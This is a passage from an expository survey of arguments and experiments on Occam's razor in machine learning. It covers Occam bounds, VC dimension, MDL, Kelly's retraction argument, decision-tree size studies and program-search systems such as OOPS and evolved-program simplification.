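Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that anti-Occam algorithms are ill-posed. A formula can always be padded, so a hypothesis may have infinitely many written forms and no longest one to start from. Keeping only the shortest form of each hypothesis would remove the padding, but for some classes, finding that form requires solving the NP-hard problem that Occam algorithms were meant to avoid. They also reject the assumption about resemblance. An Occam algorithm's length limit is never below the length of the true rule, so the rule is always among the candidates. A learner who knows nothing about the rule can start at length zero and raise the limit until a hypothesis fits, but a learner confined to some other small set needs prior knowledge that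 the set contains a good hypothesis.

Shalizi sympathises with much of this reply but considers it unfair to call the anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined. He thinks they are well defined but depend on how one writes the hypotheses down, just as the original Occam algorithms do.

Even if Shalizi is right about this, the argument about reaching the true rule still supports ordering hypotheses by length, but only as a convenience. Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that any whole-number scale with a lowest value could replace length. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses more likely to be true, and they defend the razor only as a practical way to organise a search when little else is known. They suggest that the philosophical passages in the 1987 paper are "decorative prose", written to give a technical result wider appeal.

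### Does learning require compression?

Herrmann also complained that the theorem shows only that a learner who compresses will predict well, when it would be more interesting to know that every successful learner could have compressed. Board and Pitt had proved a partial result of this kind in 1990. If a class is "strongly closed under exception lists", it has a polynomial-time learner if and only if it has an Occam algorithm. The condition roughly means that one can attach a list of exceptions to any hypothesis and get another hypothesis in the class that is not much longer than the two parts together. Many classes of logical formulas meet this condition.

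Exception lists can turn any learner into a compressor. Suppose a learner can reach any chosen error rate ε on a sample with a program of 100/ε bits. Given a million examples and an ε of 0.1%, its program is 100,000 bits long and gets 1,000 examples wrong. If each input takes 30 bits to write down, listing the inputs it gets wrong adds 30,000 bits. The program and list together reproduce a million answers in 130,000 bits. If ε shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, the total grows only as that square root, which is slow enough for an Occam algorithm.

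However, the list barely helps with new cases, because it records the learner's mistakes on the sample, much as the list of flipped bits did for the alternating string. The Occam bound guarantees that the combined program's error is at most 9%, whereas applying the same learner directly to the source of the data could guarantee an error of at most 0.1%. This supports Keinath-Esmail and Louis's reading that the result shows an Occam algorithm exists wherever this kind of learning is feasible, but not that it has any advantage over another learner.

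### Dependence on language, and no free lunch

The b in the bound is a length in a particular language, and changing the language can add the length of an interpreter. Adding 2,000 bits for an interpreter raises the bound by 14 percentage points with 10,000 examples, but by only about a hundredth of a point with 10 million. Sterkenburg stresses that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, someone can design another in which it is complex.

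Appealing to Kolmogorov complexity does not remove the difficulty. Keinath-Esmail and Louis report a dilemma that Neth described in 2023. Solomonoff's ideal method cannot be computed and becomes independent of language only in the long run, while its computable approximations depend on the chosen language.

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, some choice is still unavoidable. Suppose a rule has three yes-or-no inputs, which makes eight possible cases, and a learner has seen the answers to six of them. Four rules agree with everything the learner has seen, one for each way of answering the other two cases. Averaged over these four rules, every method of prediction gets one of the two cases right. In larger problems too, if all possible rules count equally, a preference for short programs does no better on unseen cases than a preference for long ones, or than guessing.

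This does not contradict the Occam bound. If coin tosses decide the answers for 10,000 different inputs, the probability that any program of up to 1,000 bits fits them is below 2^(−8,999). The bound remains true, but there is almost never a short program to which anyone could apply it. Finding a short program that fits is therefore informative in itself, because most possible rules would not have allowed it. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos drew a sceptical conclusion from the same mathematics. Sterkenburg quotes him as saying that the theorem applies if, "by good fortune", a small set chosen beforehand contains a hypothesis that fits, and that it gives no guidance on choosing the set. (Domingos also developed an argument about the number of models a search tries.)

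In practice such luck is common. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the important question for machine learning is why the data people care about are so simple. The theorems on learning either assume that the data are simple or leave the question open.

### Simple classes instead of simple hypotheses

Sterkenburg finds a justification that survives these objections, based on the simplicity of a whole hypothesis class. He measures this by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "admit everyone taller than h" have a VC dimension of 1. For one person, h can be chosen to give either answer, but for two people of different heights, no h admits the shorter and rejects the taller. Rules that admit everyone between two heights have a VC dimension of 2.

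A class of programs with at most b bits has a VC dimension of at most b, because there are fewer than 2^(b+1) such programs and producing every pattern for n cases takes 2^n of them. A class with a low VC dimension can still contain long programs, as Shalizi's list shows. Having few parameters does not guarantee a low VC dimension. Curves of the form sin(αx) have a single parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite because, with a suitable α, they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Unlike the length of an individual hypothesis, the VC dimension does not depend on the language used to write the hypotheses.

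The central theorem of statistical learning theory is that if a class of hypotheses has finite VC dimension, then with enough examples the error of every hypothesis on the sample is probably close to its true error. Choosing the hypothesis with the lowest sample error is then a good method. No method has such a guarantee if the VC dimension is infinite. The gap between sample error and true error shrinks roughly as the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. Sterkenburg's "means-ends" argument is that anyone who wants the guarantee has to express what they know about the problem as a simple class, and that the guarantee is better the simpler the class is.

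The guarantee is "model-relative", meaning it compares the chosen hypothesis only with the others in the class. If someone uses height thresholds to predict who enjoys jazz, a few thousand examples will reliably give them nearly the best threshold, but the predictions will still be useless. A hypothesis can go wrong because the whole class is poor or because the learner picked badly within it, and the theorem limits only the second kind of error. By this argument alone, the best class would have a single member, which gives it a VC dimension of 0 and leaves nothing to learn. In Sterkenburg's account, prior knowledge has to counter this preference for small classes, since people usually know enough to see that a very small class would leave out every good hypothesis.

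Often a learner doesn't know enough to choose one small class. Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization* (2025), extends the argument to such cases. The learner arranges many classes in a sequence, such as polynomials of increasing degree, then chooses the hypothesis with the smallest sum of sample error and a penalty that increases with the VC dimension of its class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called this structural risk minimisation. It balances fit against simplicity, as MDL does with its two terms.

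Preferring simpler hypotheses seems to assume that the world is simple, and the philosopher John Norton has argued that appeals to simplicity always stand in for specific facts about the subject. Sterkenburg replies that the preference is worthwhile even for someone who has no opinion about the world. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Without a ranking, the error guarantee is proportional to √(100 + ln(1/δ)). With a ranking that gives every class equal weight, the guarantee for class n is proportional to √(n + ln 100 + ln(1/δ)). Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the guarantee is much tighter for small classes and only slightly looser for the largest.

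For δ = 0.05, the ranking makes the bound 44% smaller if the best hypothesis is in class 25 and 2% larger if it is in class 100. The ranking improves the guarantee for 95 of the 100 classes.

The user may still have bad luck with a large class, where the guarantee was useless from the start. Sterkenburg points out that the user will then probably notice. For a hypothesis from an early class, the error on the sample is a good indication of the true error, so a high sample error is a warning. If the method selects a hypothesis from a late class despite the penalty, that also suggests the sequence of classes suits the problem badly. In either case the user can choose different classes.

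This seems to be the best defence of the razor in statistical learning theory, and it is modest. It assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, and it justifies ranking hypothesis classes by capacity but doesn't determine which hypotheses belong in the early classes. Sterkenburg does not claim that it covers the less well understood techniques of deep learning. He also leaves open how to interpret very large networks that predict well without any penalty for complexity.

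### Is the razor arbitrary or false?

Critics of minimum description length (MDL) call it arbitrary because a different code would favour a different hypothesis. Grünwald accepts this about the simple two-part version, in which the user has to invent a code for hypotheses. Later versions use one code for a whole family of hypotheses, chosen to perform as well as possible in the worst case. The resulting measure of complexity is roughly the number of distinguishable patterns the family can fit, and rewriting the formulas does not change it.

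Two laws from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, illustrate the difference. Stevens's law relates perceived brightness to light intensity by a power function, and Fechner's law by a logarithm. Both have two adjustable parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four data points from Fechner's law with added noise and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though the data came from Fechner's law. Stevens's law can fit more patterns, and the later versions of MDL penalize it for this.

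Grünwald concedes that some arbitrariness remains when the set of hypotheses is infinitely rich. The user must then divide it into a sequence of families, and equally reasonable divisions may lead to different conclusions from small samples. He adds that every method that selects among such families has this problem, and that the only alternative is to treat all hypotheses alike and overfit badly. Sterkenburg's sequence of classes involves the same choice.

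Grünwald defends MDL against the objection that preferring simple models must be a mistake because the world is complex. He replies that MDL is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Suppose the data follow the curve e^x between −1 and 1, with noise, and the hypotheses are polynomials. Every hypothesis is then false, since no polynomial equals e^x, but the best quadratic stays within about 0.05 of the curve, a difference too small to detect from a few noisy points. As data accumulate, MDL selects polynomials of higher and higher degree, which approach the true curve. A polynomial of very high degree fitted to the first few points would match them perfectly but might predict new ones disastrously. The simple fit's error on the known points also gives a fair impression of its error on new ones.

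On this view, how simple a hypothesis should be depends on the amount of data. The same is true in the Occam bound, where a 1,000-bit hypothesis is too long for 1,000 examples but very short for a million.

### Fewest changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly rejects any attempt to justify the razor by prediction error. Sterkenburg reports that Kelly thinks the razor should help find the true theory, whereas these theorems concern passive prediction. People act on their theories, and their actions can change the source of later data.

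Kelly's alternative is to count retractions, the times a scientist changes an announced answer. *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, an explanation on an online forum, presents it as a game in which a scientist must work out how many kinds of particle exist. The number is finite, and new kinds appear one at a time, at unpredictable intervals. The scientist announces a number and may revise it. Kelly's version of the razor recommends announcing the number of kinds seen so far.

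Suppose 11 kinds have appeared and an impatient scientist announces 12. If no new kind appears for a long time, the scientist has to switch to 11 or risk being wrong forever. If the twelfth kind then appears, the scientist has to switch back to 12. A cautious colleague who reports only the kinds seen so far would change answers once instead of twice. No strategy that is sure to reach the truth eventually can guarantee fewer changes than the cautious one.

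In Kelly's sense, a theory is simple if a world where it is true can never look like a more complex one. A world with 256 particles can look for a while like a world with 254, but no one can ever observe a 255th particle in a world with 254. This kind of simplicity does not depend on description length. In many languages 256 has a shorter description than 254, because it is a power of two, but a scientist who has seen 254 particles should still say 254.

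In the forum discussion, one commenter thinks the rules of the game, with an adversary who controls the evidence, were chosen to make this strategy win. Another considers a device that has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. Almost anyone would predict another particle in ten seconds, but Kelly's razor doesn't recommend that prediction, and Kelly accepts this. The razor's recommendation also depends on how one describes the possibilities. If the choice is between "always every ten seconds" and "sometimes every ten seconds", the regular pattern becomes the simple theory again. Kelly's theorem doesn't assume that simple worlds are more probable, but it gives little help with the next prediction. It also counts only public announcements, so it doesn't penalize a scientist who privately works through elaborate theories first.

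### Programs found long and shortened later

The Occam bound also does not depend on how a program was found. It holds for all programs in the code at once, so it holds for whichever one a search returns, no matter how many times the search used the examples.

Suppose a large-first search finds a program of 50,000 bits that fits 10,000 examples. The formula gives an error bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. If someone then shortens the program to 1,000 bits and it still fits every example, its error is at most 7% with 99% confidence, the same bound it would have if a search in order of length had found it. This guarantee also covers the long program if the two give the same answers to all inputs, but not if the shortening changed some answers, as pruning and distillation may. Researchers have used compression in this way to compute bounds for large neural networks.

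The code, however, must not depend on the examples. Sterkenburg discusses a learner who looks at the data, constructs a hypothesis that fits them perfectly, and then puts it in a class of its own at the head of the sequence. The guarantee does not apply, because it covers only choices made before the data arrived. For the same reason, if a compressor builds a table of abbreviations from the examples, the table counts as part of the program. If an engineer tries 16 codes and keeps the one that gives the shortest result, the choice adds four bits to the program's length. A code fixed in advance can be as elaborate as its designer likes, and could even contain a large network trained on other data. A program that such a code shortens to 1,000 bits gets the same 7% bound, even if it would fill a book in any ordinary programming language.

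## Experiments with decision trees of different sizes

A decision tree classifies a case by applying yes-or-no tests to its features, such as whether a patient is over 60. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the class. The size of a tree is either its number of tests or its number of leaves.

If there are only a few features, a computer can list every tree that fits a set of examples. Researchers can then check whether smaller trees do better on new cases, without depending on which tree a search happens to find.

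### Every tree that fits

Murphy and Pazzani (1994) did this on a massively parallel computer in *Exploring the Decision Forest*. Their main task had five yes-or-no features, A, B, X, Y and Z, which makes 32 possible cases. The right answer was "yes" if A and B were both true, or if X, Y and Z were all true. The smallest correct tree has eight tests. It tests A and B once each, and X, Y and Z twice each, once for each way "A and B" can fail.

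In each of 100 trials, they drew 20 of the 32 cases at random, built every tree that classified all 20 correctly, and measured its error on the other 12. They left out trees with any test that sent all the training cases down one branch. On average, 377 trees with eight tests fitted the training cases, and about 18 of these also classified the other 12 cases correctly. With 13 tests, about 5,070 trees fitted the training cases, and 67 of these got the other 12 right. The share of fully correct trees fell from about 5% to just over 1%.

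Average error rose steadily as the number of tests in a tree increased from 7 to 16, consistent with Occam's razor. But among smaller trees, those with 5 tests were more accurate on average than those with 4, and those with 7 were more accurate than those with 6.

The pattern held when Murphy and Pazzani kept only representative training sets, so unrepresentative samples don't fully explain it. It also held when they trained on 31 of the 32 cases, because no tree with fewer than eight tests classifies all 32 correctly. A smaller tree that fits the 31 training cases must therefore get the last one wrong.

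They then ran 1,000 trials to see which tree a learner should choose. The smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more likely to be the more accurate one, and its advantage usually grew with the difference in size. Always choosing the smallest tree also worked better than always choosing one a fixed number of tests larger. But a learner could do better still by looking at how small the smallest tree was:

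| Tests in the smallest tree that fits | Share of trials | Size most likely to be most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 2 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 5 |
| 4 | 30.0% | 5 |
| 5 | 35.1% | 5 |
| 6 | 21.1% | 8 |
| 7 | 7.1% | 8 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 8 |

In 599 of the 1,000 trials, some larger size was a better choice than the smallest. When the smallest tree had six tests, a random tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and less accurate about 23% of the time. When the smallest had seven, the tree with eight was more accurate only slightly more often than it was less accurate (34.5% to 31.2%). When the smallest had five, it was a better choice than a tree with eight, even though the smallest correct tree has eight.

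The result also depended on the task. When the rule was just "A", or "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate. On a data set about landing the space shuttle, error rose with tree size across the whole range. On one about prescribing contact lenses, the smallest trees were not always best. In a follow-up, Murphy found that preferring small trees worked well when the true rule was simple, and preferring large ones worked well when it was complex.

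These results don't contradict the Occam bound. With 20 examples and 99% confidence, the bound guarantees nothing about a hypothesis longer than 22 bits, and an eight-test tree needs about 26 bits for its shape and answers alone. Murphy and Pazzani still advise a learner who knows nothing about the task to prefer simple trees, because so many complex trees fit the data that picking a good one requires some other source of knowledge.

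### Adding tests to a finished tree

In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, Webb (1996) started from C4.5, a standard program that grows a decision tree one test at a time. He wrote a second program that enlarges the finished tree without changing its answers on any training example.

C4.5 stops adding tests once the tree accounts adequately for the training examples. A region with no examples gets the label of whatever leaf it falls under. In Webb's illustration, C4.5 labels everything with A up to 5 as positive, because all three examples there are positive. But none of those three has B above 5, and the five examples elsewhere in the data that do are all negative. Webb scores the evidence for a label as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of relevant examples and P the number that have the label. This gives 4/5, or 80%, for positive and 6/7, or 86%,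 for negative. His program therefore adds a test on B and labels the empty region negative.

He tried this on 13 data sets, mostly medical, and split each one at random 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The additions typically made the trees about 50% larger. He ran each data set with and without C4.5's own pruning, which gave 26 comparisons. Accuracy rose significantly in 15 of them and fell significantly in two, both on the same thyroid data, where it dropped from 99.51% to 99.46%. The 100 splits of a data set overlap heavily, so the tests overstate the significance of these differences, but average accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 data sets.

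The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points, and pruning often helped as much or more. The results on diabetes among Pima Indians show how the two combine:

| Tree for the diabetes data | Nodes | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| As grown | 165 | 70.2% |
| As grown, with additions | 239 | 71.3% |
| Pruned | 112 | 72.2% |
| Pruned, with additions | 164 | 72.8% |

The best tree was almost exactly as large as the one C4.5 had first grown, but more accurate. Pruning had removed tests with little support in the data, and Webb's program had added better-supported ones. Webb says his results aren't an argument for complexity for its own sake or against pruning. But they do refute the claim that, of two trees that give the same answers on the training examples, the smaller will usually predict better.

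### Counting tests or counting bits

Needham and Dowe (2001) replied in *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* that these experiments measured simplicity badly. They proposed using message length instead of the number of nodes. Message length, like the total in MDL, is the number of bits for the tree plus the number of bits for the classes of the training examples. They reported that experiments support the razor when simplicity is measured this way.

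The two measures can differ because tests don't all take the same number of bits. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, a web page from Monash University, explains that a yes-or-no feature cannot usefully appear twice on the same path, so tests further down have fewer features to choose from and take fewer bits to name. With five features, naming the first test takes 2.3 bits, and a fifth test on the same path takes none. If each node also needs one bit to mark it as a test or a leaf, a chain of five tests takes 17.9 bits and a bushier tree with four tests takes 16.9. Adding the bits for the examples' classes could easily reverse that order. Murphy and Pazzani's anomalies concerned trees that differed by only one or two tests, and a change of measure matters most when the difference is that small.

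The tree with the shortest message can also be one that makes mistakes. Suppose a leaf covers 20 examples, one of which has the wrong class. Stating that there is one exception and identifying it takes about 9 bits. With 100 features to choose from, each additional test also takes about 9 bits, so isolating the exception with two tests would lengthen the message. Murphy and Pazzani considered only trees without mistakes. Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal (1995), in *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning*, used description length to decide which branches to cut, and reported good accuracy and small trees in a comparison with three other pruning methods.

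This reply works better against Murphy and Pazzani than against Webb. Webb's extra tests cover regions without training examples, so they lengthen the encoding of the tree without shortening that of the data. A learner that minimises message length would never add them, yet they improved the predictions. Webb noted this, and added that finding the most probable hypothesis is not necessarily the same as predicting most accurately.

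### Domingos's two razors

Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that people use "Occam's razor" to mean two different rules. The first is to prefer the simpler of two models that will do equally well on new cases, because simplicity is a goal in itself. The second is to prefer the simpler of two models that fit the training data equally well, because it will probably do better on new cases. Domingos accepted the first rule and rejected the second. Webb takes much the same position, recommending simple hypotheses because they are easier to understand, communicate and use.

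Domingos attributed overfitting to the number of models a search tries. The more it tries, the more likely it is that one fits the data by luck, and length matters only because there are more long models to try. The derivation of the Occam bound uses the same reasoning, but the bound depends on the number of models the search could have returned, whereas Domingos counted only those it tried.

Domingos (2000) developed a method in *Beyond Occam's Razor* that estimates a hypothesis's error on new cases from the search steps that led to it. The same hypothesis can therefore have different expected errors depending on how a search reached it, which Domingos thought was right. Two versions of the method significantly improved the accuracy of a program that learns rules.

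But the number of attempts is not enough by itself. A program that copies the training examples into a table makes only one attempt and fits the examples perfectly, but can't predict anything about new ones. The table's contents depend on the examples, so a fair count would have to include all the tables that other examples would have produced. The same problem affects any search that uses the data to choose what to try next, as nearly all practical searches do.

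### Optimal trees against greedy ones

Recent work on decision trees offers a test of this argument and a direct comparison of the two search strategies. The standard program, CART, uses large-first search, growing a large tree and then pruning it. It is greedy, meaning that it chooses the split that looks best at the moment and never revisits that choice. Optimal methods use short-first search. They find a tree that provably makes the fewest errors on the training data within a set size limit.

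Optimal search covers far more trees than greedy search. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4 (at most four tests on any path) with 20 features. An optimal method has to rule out all the worse ones, although it can discard many at a time. A greedy learner makes at most 15 choices among 20 features, or 300 comparisons. If the amount of searching determined how much a tree overfits, optimal trees should overfit far more than greedy ones.

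In the largest comparison so far, *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) tested optimal trees and CART's greedy ones on 109 real data sets. With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate on new cases, by 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. Without a depth limit, CART did slightly better than the optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times as large. Earlier studies disagreed about which method was more accurate, mainly because some limited CART's depth and others did not.

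The optimal trees overfitted more than greedy trees of the same depth only when training data were scarce and the trees' size had not been tuned. Choosing the size by testing on held-out examples eliminated this extra overfitting, and the optimal trees were more accurate on noisy artificial data. Domingos's worry about extensive search is therefore justified for small samples, but a few rounds of testing on held-out data were enough to address it in these experiments.

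More data did not make the greedy trees resemble the optimal ones. With enough examples generated by an eight-leaf tree, both methods reached 100% accuracy, but CART used 11 leaves. On 10,000 records from an electricity market, CART needed more than 100 leaves to match an optimal tree with eight.

Greedy search can go wrong even on a simple rule. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is true. Neither feature alone helps predict the answer, so a greedy learner may test an irrelevant feature first. Three tests are enough for a correct tree, but they improve predictions only in combination. Ordinary pruning doesn't repair a bad first test, because it cuts branches off from the bottom and leaves the tests above them in place.

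Small trees were not better for every kind of rule. On generated data where the label was "yes" if a weighted sum of the features exceeded a threshold, unlimited CART was more accurate than the optimal trees unless there was a lot of noise. Such a rule is short as a formula, but a tree has to approximate its slanted boundary with many small steps.

Optimal search finds small trees but can take a lot of computing time. For trees of depth 4, the method that van der Linden and colleagues used took seconds on 100,000 examples with 100 yes-or-no features, but more than two hours with 300. They consider depths beyond five hard to reach, while the running time of greedy methods grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

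Much of that time is unnecessary. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that most of the harm from greedy choices comes from those made near the root. Their method therefore searches thoroughly among the first few tests, assuming that the tests below them are chosen greedily. On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, it took about 10 seconds, a faster version took about one second, and an optimal method took about 1,000 seconds. The trees were nearly as small and accurate as optimal ones.

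Heile and colleagues have also revived Murphy and Pazzani's idea of listing all the good trees. Their program approximates the set of all trees whose combined penalty for errors and leaves is close to the lowest possible, and in most tests it recovers almost the whole set. Users can then choose a tree from the set for other reasons, such as fairness or agreement with what they know about causes.

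### From trees to larger programs

The lessons about pruning and testing should also hold for other programs. A compressor that can only delete parts keeps the overall plan of the large solution, including its early mistakes, so one that can also rearrange the program might do better. Held-out examples can show the right size for any kind of program.

It is much less clear that the measurements of size carry over to programs, because a decision tree cannot reuse its parts. The tree for Murphy and Pazzani's main rule has to repeat its tests of X, Y and Z, whereas a program could define them once and call them twice. Baum's argument for compact programs depends on this kind of reuse, so experiments with trees cannot confirm or refute it. They also provide little evidence about how hard it is to find short programs in general. Optimal methods for trees are feasible partly because the branches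 below a test can be solved separately, but the parts of an ordinary program or a neural network usually depend on one another.

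## Program-search systems that write first and shorten afterwards

Unlike a decision tree, a program can reuse its parts, and this helps both search strategies. A short-first search can reach complicated behaviour with a few instructions, and a large-first search can merge repeated parts as well as delete useless ones. The systems below were tested on different tasks, so there is no direct comparison of the strategies, but the records are detailed enough to show where each one gets stuck.

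### Short programs first

Levin search gives more running time to more probable programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* adapts it to a series of tasks. The system, OOPS, stores every successful program so that later ones can call it or copy from it. For each new task, it spends half its time on programs that add instructions to the end of the latest successful one. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which must also solve all the earlier tasks. A program can also contain instructions that change how likely the search is to pick each later instruction.

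Schmidhuber tested OOPS on an ordinary personal computer with a language of 73 instructions and two series of 30 tasks. In the first series, the program receives a number n and must write n ones followed by n twos. The second is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with n disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, but a very short program can produce them all. It calls itself to move everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and calls itself again to put the rest on top.

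OOPS solved the first case of ones and twos in less than a second. It solved the next four by adding instructions to its existing program, which grew to about 25 instructions and worked only for those five cases. After about a third of a day, it found a new five-instruction program that calls itself and works for every n. Finding this program took less search time than extending the old code again would have. The remaining 24 cases took about 20 milliseconds.

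There are about 2 billion strings of five instructions in this language and about 4 × 10⁴⁶ strings of 25. The search still found the longer program first, because it could build that program a few instructions at a time and test each stage. Supporters of large-first search would expect this. However, the long program did not help the search find the short one. Schmidhuber notes that the search for the general solution did not profit from the earlier solutions at all.

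In the Hanoi series, OOPS solved the one-disk puzzle immediately and the two-disk puzzle after more than a day. After about three days, it found a ten-instruction program for three disks that also worked for any number of disks. All 60 tasks took about four days. Conventional planning programs, which search through sequences of moves, tended to fail with more than 15 disks.

Only seven of the ten instructions solve the puzzle. The other three come first and make the search more likely to pick the instructions it had used for the ones and twos. Schmidhuber calculates a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for all ten instructions and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the seven alone. The longer program was therefore about 2,000 times as probable, and so much easier to find, even though the system was designed to try simple programs first. Schmidhuber estimates that the earlier task made the search about 1,000 times faster,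 reducing several years to a few days.

OOPS depends heavily on the tasks and instructions people give it. Without the ones and twos as preparation, a week of searching found no solution for more than three disks. The system doesn't generate its own easier tasks, and a badly chosen series can take longer than the final task alone. Schmidhuber also supplied special instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of pegs, and gave useful instructions a higher initial probability. He estimates that with only the seven essential instructions in the language, the search could have solved ten disks in less than an hour without any preparation.

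Faster computers would not extend the search very far. Schmidhuber imagines a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limits of computation. In a minute, it might find an additional program of 200 bits that runs for 10²⁰ steps, but it could not find a similar program of 300 bits for centuries. Useful software is far longer, so this kind of search can produce it only in pieces.

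### Merging a list of examples

A large-first search can start with a program that takes no effort to find. In *Inducing Probabilistic Programs by Bayesian Program Merging*, Hwang, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2011) start with a program that lists all the examples verbatim and picks one at random. Their examples are drawings of plants, stored as nested lists in which each node has a colour, a size and possibly further nodes attached.

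Here is a small case modelled on one of theirs, without sizes and with the letters r, g and b for red, green and blue. The starting program contains two small trees:

```
choose one of:
  (node r (node r (node g) (node g)))
  (node r (node r (node b) (node b)))
```

To find a repeated part, the system lays two expressions on top of each other and compares them symbol by symbol. It keeps whatever agrees and puts a variable wherever they differ. For these two trees, the result is a function with two variables:

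```
F(x, y) = (node r (node r (node x) (node y)))
choose one of:  F(g, g)   F(b, b)
```

Hwang and colleagues measure a program's size by the number of symbols in its main body and in the bodies of its functions. The first version has 17 symbols and the second has 15. The two arguments are always the same, so one is enough, and replacing y with x throughout reduces the size to 13. The saving grows with the number of trees of this form:

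| Trees in the list | Symbols, listed verbatim | Function with two arguments | Function with one argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 | 81 | 39 | 29 |
| 100 | 801 | 309 | 209 |

All three versions produce the same trees with the same probabilities, so the shorter ones don't predict new trees better. To generalise, the system has to change what the program does. It can remove an argument of a function and put a typical value or a random choice in its place. For example, if a function draws two flowers with colour values of 213 and 220 for the same petal, the system can replace both values with their mean, 216.5. The new program is shorter but fits the two flowers slightly less well.

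The system decides whether such a change is worthwhile by multiplying the probability that the program assigns to the examples by e^(−α × size). Maximising this product is equivalent to minimising a two-part description length, where α is the amount each symbol adds to the length. Replacing very different colours with their mean would save just as many symbols, but the program would assign the examples a much lower probability.

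The same operation can produce recursion, which lets a program generalise a long way from very little. Take a stack of two nodes, (node (node a)). The system first defines F(x) = (node x) and rewrites the stack as F(F(a)). The argument of F is sometimes a and sometimes another call to F. The system can therefore remove the argument and let the function choose between these two possibilities:

```
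F = (node (choose a or F))
```

This program produces stacks of every height. If it chooses each option half the time, a stack of k nodes has probability 2⁻ᵏ and takes k bits to specify. The program has five symbols, while a verbatim stack of k nodes has k + 1. At three bits per symbol, the recursive program plus the k bits is shorter than the verbatim stack only when the stack has more than six nodes, and at two bits per symbol, only when it has more than eight. In the examples in *Inducing Probabilistic Programs by Bayesian Program Merging*, the system likewise introduces recursion only once the observed structures are long enough, and the length required depends on α.

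Given ten drawings of flowers, the system recovered a function that draws a flower, and from other data it recovered stems that grow by recursion and branches that end in flowers. These results show that a verbatim list can be a workable starting point, but not that the method is competitive, because Hwang and colleagues generated the drawings with programs in the same language and describe their report as a status update with illustrative examples. They expect many obstacles before program induction can compete with other machine learning on real problems. The method also needs data with visible parts, and they leave open how to write the initial program when an example is just a row of measurements.

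### Deleting code from evolved programs

Genetic programming is another way to find a working program without regard to its length. It starts with a population of random programs, keeps those that do best on the training cases, and mutates and recombines them to produce new ones. Spector and Helmuth note in *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber* (2014) that the resulting programs often include unnecessary code, and that some newer techniques tend to produce enormous programs.

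Specialists call this excess "bloat", especially when programs keep growing from one generation to the next. It wastes computing time and makes programs hard to read. Researchers first shortened programs to make them easier to understand, but noticed that some programs that had failed on new cases passed them after being shortened. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) studied this effect systematically in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*.

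The experiment used 24 problems from a collection based on homework for introductory programming courses, such as finding the median of three numbers or replacing spaces with line breaks. The researchers took about 900 evolved programs that had passed every training case in earlier runs. The programs were in Push, a language in which instructions can come in any order and still form a valid program, so deleting one never causes a syntax error.

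The simplifier deletes one or a few randomly chosen pieces and reruns the program on the training cases. If the errors are unchanged, it keeps the shorter version. Otherwise it restores the old one. It repeats this 10,000 times. Helmuth and colleagues compared five variants and ran each one 100 times on every program, about 450,000 simplifications in total.

Most programs shrank to half their size or less, and the share that passed all the unseen test cases rose from 65% to 76%:

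| Program before simplification | Simplified versions | Passed all unseen cases afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Had failed some unseen cases | 156,404 | 34% |
| Had passed all unseen cases | 293,000 | 99% |

Simplification therefore repaired about a third of the faulty programs and broke just over 1% of the good ones. For the median problem, the share of programs that passed rose by as much as 25 percentage points. But simplification did harm on a problem about doubling letters, where one of the six programs often broke. Under one variant, only 37 of that program's 100 simplified versions still passed. The overall figures depend mostly on the easier problems, because two problems contributed 100 programs each and four others contributed only one or two.

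The procedure can improve generalisation because it preserves the program's behaviour only on the training cases. Most earlier work on simplifying evolved programs used algebraic rules, such as replacing x + 0 with x. Such rules never change an output, so they can't repair a wrong answer on a new case.

Among the programs that had failed on unseen cases, those that shrank to fewer than about 25 elements were much more likely to pass afterwards than those that stayed large. This is weaker evidence than the comparison before and after simplification, because hard problems may produce programs that are both long and faulty. The five problems with the worst results on unseen cases were among those whose programs remained largest. The variant that produced the smallest programs on average ranked last of the five variants on unseen cases, although the differences were not statistically significant.

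In both these experiments and Webb's, whether the evidence supported a part of the program may have mattered more than how many parts there were. The results seem to conflict because Webb made finished decision trees more accurate by adding tests. But both procedures kept the answers on the training examples and changed only answers that the examples didn't determine. Nearby examples supported the tests Webb added, whereas much of the code that Helmuth and colleagues deleted had no support in the training cases.

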